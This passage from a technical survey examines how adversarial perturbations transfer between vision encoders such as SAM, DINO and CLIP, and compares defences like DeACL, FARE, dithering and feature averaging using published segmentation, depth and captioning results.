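Lu and colleagues warn against this direction. Li and colleagues nevertheless report perturbations that transfer between segmentation models, further evidence that leaving the manifold doesn't by itself prevent transfer. A density model has no segmentation architecture to overfit, but it may well have its own quirks. Using one also loses the attacker's main advantage when the victim does use a public encoder, because the density model doesn't account for that encoder's weaknesses.

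### Resizing, flipping and preprocessing

An attacker who doesn't know the target encoder usually doesn't know its input format either. SAM takes 1024×1024-pixel images, many DINO models take 224×224, and patches may be 14 or 16 pixels wide. Even a perturbation that exploits a weakness shared by both encoders has to remain effective after the image is resized and divided into patches for the target.

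Shrinking an image from 1024×1024 to 224×224 averages about 21 pixels into one. If the perturbation changed each of them independently by plus or minus 8 grey levels, the average would typically change by only 1.7. Averaging weakens a smooth pattern much less, since neighbouring pixels change together. This may partly explain why translation invariance, which favours smooth patterns, helped PATA on both larger SAMs.

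Flipping leaves a perturbation's strength unchanged but misaligns it with the content it was computed for. In Pulfer and colleagues' tests, a horizontal flip lowered the clean mIoU of DINOv2 ViT-S by only 0.1 points, and a strong blur lowered it by 1.1. A system could therefore apply either to every image, for security or by accident, with little loss of segmentation accuracy.

Attackers can prepare for this by randomly flipping and resizing images, as in SIA, but these changes are awkward to combine with feature matching. PATA compares feature maps position by position, and resizing the attacked image changes the size of its feature map, so the two maps no longer correspond. The encoder's position information would also need adjusting. Zheng and colleagues left input diversity out of their tests for these reasons.

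Most transfer experiments pass the perturbed image directly to a target whose preprocessing is known. Meta's public SAM service is closer to what an attacker would face, and only some perturbed images still worked there.

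## Defences trained against feature distortion

A developer can defend against feature distortion by training the encoder so that no permitted perturbation moves its features far. This form of adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, requires no labels. One round of training could therefore in principle protect every task that uses the encoder, and the upper bounds on task loss offer some support for this. But when Kowalczuk and colleagues tested the defence on segmentation and depth estimation, the encoder resisted feature distortion and still failed almost completely under task-specific attacks.

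### How DeACL trains an encoder

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, introduced the method that Kowalczuk and colleagues tested, called DeACL. It starts with an encoder that has had ordinary training, the teacher $f_T$, and trains a copy of it, the student $f_S$, to minimise

$$L = d\big(f_S(x),f_T(x)\big)+\lambda\,d\big(f_S(x+\delta),f_S(x)\big),\qquad \lambda=2$$

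where $d$ is a loss that falls as cosine similarity rises, such as $1-\cos$. The first term keeps the student's clean features close to the teacher's, and the second holds the attacked features close to the clean ones. If the two similarities are 0.95 and 0.7, the loss is 0.05 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.65.

The perturbation δ comes from five PGD steps that push the student's features away from the teacher's clean features. DeACL recomputes δ as the student changes, so the student trains against its current weaknesses. Using a single loss term to pull the attacked features directly towards the teacher's worked less well.

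DeACL's main attraction is its shorter training time. Suppose training without labels takes 10 times as many iterations as ordinary training, and adversarial training makes each iteration 7 times slower. Doing both at once takes 70 times as long as ordinary training, but doing one after the other, as DeACL does, takes only about 17 times as long. In the paper's tests, DeACL took 0.45 GPU-days, compared with 12.6 for the most robust earlier method.

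DeACL also worked. A ResNet-18 encoder trained with it, using a linear head on CIFAR-10, reached 80.2% accuracy on clean images, 54.0% under 20-step PGD and 45.3% under AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255 in both training and testing. These attacks used the head and the correct labels, so here resistance to feature distortion carried over to classification.

### DeACL on segmentation and depth estimation

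Kowalczuk and colleagues applied DeACL to the public DINO ViT-B/16 encoder. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet for 100 epochs, froze it and trained linear heads for each task. The table gives the scores under attacks at 8/255. The last column shows relative efficiency, calculated from the published scores, first for the original encoder and then for the DeACL version.

| Dataset and measure | Clean, original | Clean, DeACL | DeACL under EmbedAttack | DeACL under SegPGD or DepthPGD | η, original → DeACL |
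|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, mIoU | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 100% → 15% |
| ADE20K, mIoU | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 100% → 43% |
| Pascal VOC, mIoU | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 89% → 43% |
| NYU Depth, RMSE | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.71 | 57% → 23% |

On Cityscapes, EmbedAttack lowers the DeACL encoder's segmentation score by only 5 points, while SegPGD lowers it by 33, to 0.03. That is below the original encoder's score of 0.06 under SegPGD. The DeACL encoder is slightly more robust in depth estimation, where DepthPGD adds 1.03 metres of error, compared with 1.18 for the original.

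Training against feature distortion lowers performance on clean images. The segmentation score falls by 9 points on Cityscapes, a fifth of its value, and by 3 and 5 points on the other two datasets. The depth error rises by 7 centimetres.

Resistance to EmbedAttack rose and clean scores fell mainly during the first 10 or so epochs, then both levelled off. Resistance to the task-specific attacks hardly changed over 100 epochs, except in classification on STL-10, where it improved during the first 20. More training of the same kind is therefore unlikely to help.

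### Why the protection doesn't reach the task

The two-pixel encoder from the section on bounds shows how this can happen. It tripled changes to the first pixel and preserved changes to the second, while the head relied mostly on the second. Suppose training cuts the factor of 3 to 1.1. The largest possible feature change also falls from 3 to 1.1, but the most a task-specific attack can take off the correct class's lead only falls from 1.04 to 1.01, because the head barely uses the first pixel. That lead was 0.5, so the label still flips.

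Another possibility is that the encoder only looks robust because adversarial training has made the loss surface so uneven or flat that PGD gets stuck and misses the encoder's weaknesses. EmbedAttack therefore can't guarantee a limit on how far the features can move. Such a guarantee would also limit SegPGD, which has to move the features to change the output.

An easy way to tell these explanations apart is to measure how far SegPGD's images move the DeACL encoder's patch tokens. If they move the tokens further than EmbedAttack's images do, EmbedAttack missed larger distortions. If they move them less, the small movements that remain possible are enough to ruin the task. Kowalczuk and colleagues don't report these distances.

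DeACL's use of cosine similarity may also contribute. DINO's ViT-B is one of the encoders whose features share a large common offset, so training could push the similarity close to 1 without protecting the part of the features that varies between images. Subtracting the mean before computing the loss would be easy to try.

A low feature distortion score doesn't guarantee that an encoder is robust on a particular task. To find out whether a segmentation system is robust, a developer has to attack it through a segmentation head. Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest training against several kinds of attack at once, possibly including attacks on each intended task. That could well work better, but it requires knowing the tasks in advance, which defeats much of the purpose of a general encoder.

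### Was it a fair test of DeACL?

Kowalczuk and colleagues tested the defence under harder conditions than the original paper, training at 4/255 and attacking at 8/255, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 8/255 for both. This could explain why SegPGD leaves so little performance, but not the gap between the two attacks, because EmbedAttack also used twice the training budget and the encoder mostly withstood it on Cityscapes.

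The data also differed. Zhang and colleagues trained the encoder and tested the classifier on the same dataset, while Kowalczuk and colleagues trained on ImageNet and tested elsewhere. They blame this mismatch for the failure and point to their classification results:

| Dataset | Clean, DeACL | EmbedAttack | PGD on the classification loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
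| STL-10 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.23 |

STL-10 is a subset of ImageNet, and the encoder keeps far more accuracy under PGD there than on the other two datasets. This partly supports their explanation, but accuracy on STL-10 still falls from 0.97 to 0.23, so most of the loss remains even when the data match. Pascal VOC also consists of ordinary photographs of animals, vehicles and furniture, much like many in ImageNet, and SegPGD reduced the score on it to 0.02.

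A smaller difference in the training settings may also matter. Zhang and colleagues found that DeACL needs strong weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. When they cut it from 0.0005 to 0.000001, accuracy under PGD fell from 54.0% to 40.5%. Kowalczuk and colleagues used no weight decay, which probably reduced robustness somewhat but is unlikely to explain an accuracy as low as 2%.

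The two papers also differ on which encoder DeACL uses to make its training perturbations. Kowalczuk and colleagues write that it is the original pre-trained encoder (the teacher), but in the DeACL paper it is the student. A student trained only on perturbations made against a fixed teacher could learn to resist those and remain vulnerable to perturbations made against itself. But if Kowalczuk and colleagues had trained it that way, EmbedAttack should have worked much better on the student than it did, so their wording is probably just imprecise. Their public code could show which encoder they used.

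The result is strong evidence about this encoder under these settings, but weaker evidence about the whole approach, because it covers one DINO model and one training run. A fair repeat would train at 8/255 with weight decay, on images like those of the downstream task, and then run SegPGD at several budgets.

### Label-free fine-tuning of CLIP

Results on CLIP are much more encouraging. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed FARE, which trains a new encoder $f$ to minimise

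$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|f(x+\delta)-f_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

where $f_{\text{orig}}$ is the public CLIP encoder. One term does both of DeACL's jobs, because the unperturbed image is also within the budget. If the loss is close to zero, the new encoder returns nearly the original features for clean and attacked images alike.

FARE uses a distance rather than cosine similarity because training with cosine similarity lets an encoder change the lengths of its feature vectors freely. This could disrupt language models connected to CLIP, which take its features at their original length. With FARE, a developer can swap in the robust encoder without changing the rest of the system. Training took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

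Schlarmann and colleagues then attacked complete vision-language models through their text output. The attacks used the correct captions or answers and ran for up to 100 APGD iterations. The table gives the COCO caption scores for LLaVA. TeCoA, an earlier method, fine-tunes CLIP adversarially with ImageNet labels.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
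| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 |

These attacks target a specific task, and the system was never trained to resist attacks on that task, yet FARE keeps about half of its clean score at 2/255. FARE also beats the method that uses labels, on both clean and attacked images. So training on features doesn't always fail the way DeACL did on DINO.

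The FARE encoder trained at 2/255 also still scores 31.0 when attacked at 4/255. Doubling the budget weakens the protection but doesn't remove it, so the budget mismatch in the DINO experiment seems less likely to fully explain that result. The comparison is loose because 8/255 is a larger attack in absolute terms.

Captions may be easier to preserve than label maps, because a caption can stay correct if the main objects remain recognisable, whereas segmentation needs nearly every patch token to be right. FARE also differs from DeACL in its loss, encoder and training budget, any of which could account for the better result.

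*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) removes one of these differences by applying FARE to DINO ViT-B/16, the same architecture Kowalczuk and colleagues used, and to DINOv2 ViT-B/14. The paper evaluates these encoders by how well their measures of image similarity match human judgements. Robust training improved this match on clean images, though robustness rarely helps clean performance. Similarity judgements don't show whether every patch token is reliable, however. Comparing the FARE and DeACL versions of DINO under SegPGD and DepthPGD would show whether the choice of loss matters for dense prediction.

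*LORE* (2025), a successor to FARE, addresses the trade-off between clean and robust performance. DeACL balances the two with a hand-picked weight, λ = 2. LORE instead treats preserving clean performance as a constraint and uses a small neural network to set the weights during training. The paper reports higher clean accuracy than FARE and better robustness, especially under stronger attacks. It also acknowledges that the weighting network is a heuristic and that the result depends on the quality of the original encoder.

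### Dithering the image

Other defences do not change the encoder's weights. In May 2026, Belousov and colleagues proposed dithering each image before passing it to the encoder. Dithering reduces the number of colour levels while roughly preserving the average colour of each area.

With three levels per colour channel, the allowed values are 0, 127.5 and 255. A pixel value of 100 becomes 127.5, which is 27.5 too high, so the algorithm lowers the neighbours it hasn't reached yet by shares of that amount. It works through the image row by row. A perturbation of 3 grey levels is mixed with rounding errors many times its size. A Gaussian blur then smooths away the dots that dithering leaves.

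The tests used DINOv2 ViT-S at 3/255, with the task's own loss. The SIA attack averages gradients over transformed copies of the image. In the last column, the attacker also tries to account for the defence.

| Defence | Clean | PGD | SIA | SIA, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pascal VOC, mIoU** | | | | |
| None | 79.3 | 10.5 | 21.3 | – |
| Blur only | 71.2 | 69.4 | 57.5 | 56.6 |
| Dithering, 3 levels | 73.0 | 71.0 | 60.8 | 57.2 |
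| Dithering, 3 levels, and blur | 72.1 | 71.4 | 64.6 | 63.2 |
| **NYU Depth, RMSE** | | | | |
| None | 0.55 | 6.41 | 4.11 | – |
| Blur only | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Dithering, 3 levels | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Dithering, 3 levels, and blur | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Blur alone recovers most of the performance lost to PGD. Adding dithering raises mIoU by another 2 points under PGD and 7 under SIA, so it helps mainly against attacks designed to survive image processing. Together, blur and dithering lower performance on clean images by about 7 points.

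Dithering and blur also worked against a feature-distortion attack on image retrieval. The attack minimised the cosine similarity between clean and attacked features, which cut the undefended score from 84.5 to 0.5. With dithering and blur, the score under attack was 75.7.

Strong diffusion denoising adds noise to the image and has a generative model remove it. It is steadier under attack but much worse on clean images, where it scores 61.3 mIoU. *Beyond Classification* (2025) shows why it is a poor fit for segmentation with an example in which the denoiser removed a boat from the image and the segmentation map came out empty.

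The results in the last column of the table are suspect because the adapted attack appears weak. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the attack rounds the image in some iterations and computes the gradient as if it hadn't. When it rounded in every iteration, it left even the undefended classifier with 91.6% accuracy, compared with 0.4% under ordinary SIA. Against three-level dithering with blur, an attacker who rounded to exactly three levels in half the iterations did slightly worse than one who ignored the defence.

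Belousov and colleagues also describe an attacker who models the rounding, but they don't mention modelling the blur. Blurring is a weighted average, so gradients pass through it exactly, and an attacker who modelled it could look for smooth perturbations that survive it. The adapted attack took less than a point off the blur-only defence's score, probably because the attacker never modelled the blur. If so, a properly adapted attack could do far more damage to every defence that uses blurring.

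This matters less for an attacker who has only the public encoder and doesn't know what processing the victim uses. But blurring is common enough to guess, and an attacker could average gradients over several kinds of blur without knowing which one the victim uses.

### Averaging the features of shifted copies

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* also needs no training. The defence shifts the image by a few pixels in every direction, encodes each copy, shifts the feature maps back into line and averages them:

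$$\hat f(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i\,f(g_i(x))$$

Here $g_i$ shifts the image and $A_i$ realigns its features. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 copies. A vision transformer's tokens sit on a coarse grid, so $A_i$ first enlarges the feature map to the size of the image. This lets it undo shifts smaller than a patch. The method then averages the result back down to the original grid.

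The idea is that content moves with the image, while a perturbation's damage changes with its exact alignment to the patches. However, the errors in the 49 copies are correlated, which limits how much averaging can reduce them. On a ViT-S under an attack that took the averaging into account, the mean correlation between errors ranged from 0.09 at the patch-embedding layer to 0.41 in the deeper layers. At the last layer, where the correlation was 0.36, averaging errors of equal size would leave about 61% of the original error, compared with 14% if the errors were uncorrelated.

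The segmentation results on Cityscapes depend heavily on the attack and its budget. Each cell shows mIoU in percent, first without the defence and then with 49 copies. CosPGD is another task-specific segmentation attack.

| Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 18.4 → 32.8 | 17.2 → 27.4 | 15.4 → 22.4 |
| SegPGD | 1.0 → 23.5 | 0.5 → 9.1 | 0.4 → 2.3 |

At 8/255, the budget in Kowalczuk and colleagues' tests, SegPGD still destroys the output.

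For depth estimation with DINOv2 at 8/255, the defence lowered the attacked RMSE on ViT-B from 0.645 to 0.564. The clean error was 0.396, so the defence undid about a third of the damage. On ViT-L, it lowered the RMSE only from 0.588 to 0.573. These results are little evidence of how well the defence would work against a strong attack, because the attack tested was weak. At the same budget, DepthPGD raised the error of a ViT-B model to 2.74.

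The paper reports classification scores against an attacker who knows about the averaging, but no such scores for segmentation or depth. On CIFAR-10, averaging raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 48.2% to 56.1%. When the attacker took every shifted copy into account, accuracy was 53.6%, so about two thirds of the gain remained. An encoder without adversarial training could do much worse.

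The paper argues that adapting the attack is impractical because memory use for one 224×224 image rises from about 0.35 to 10.6 gigabytes. This is a weak barrier, since many consumer graphics cards have more memory than that, and an attacker can use a few random shifts at each step instead of all 49.
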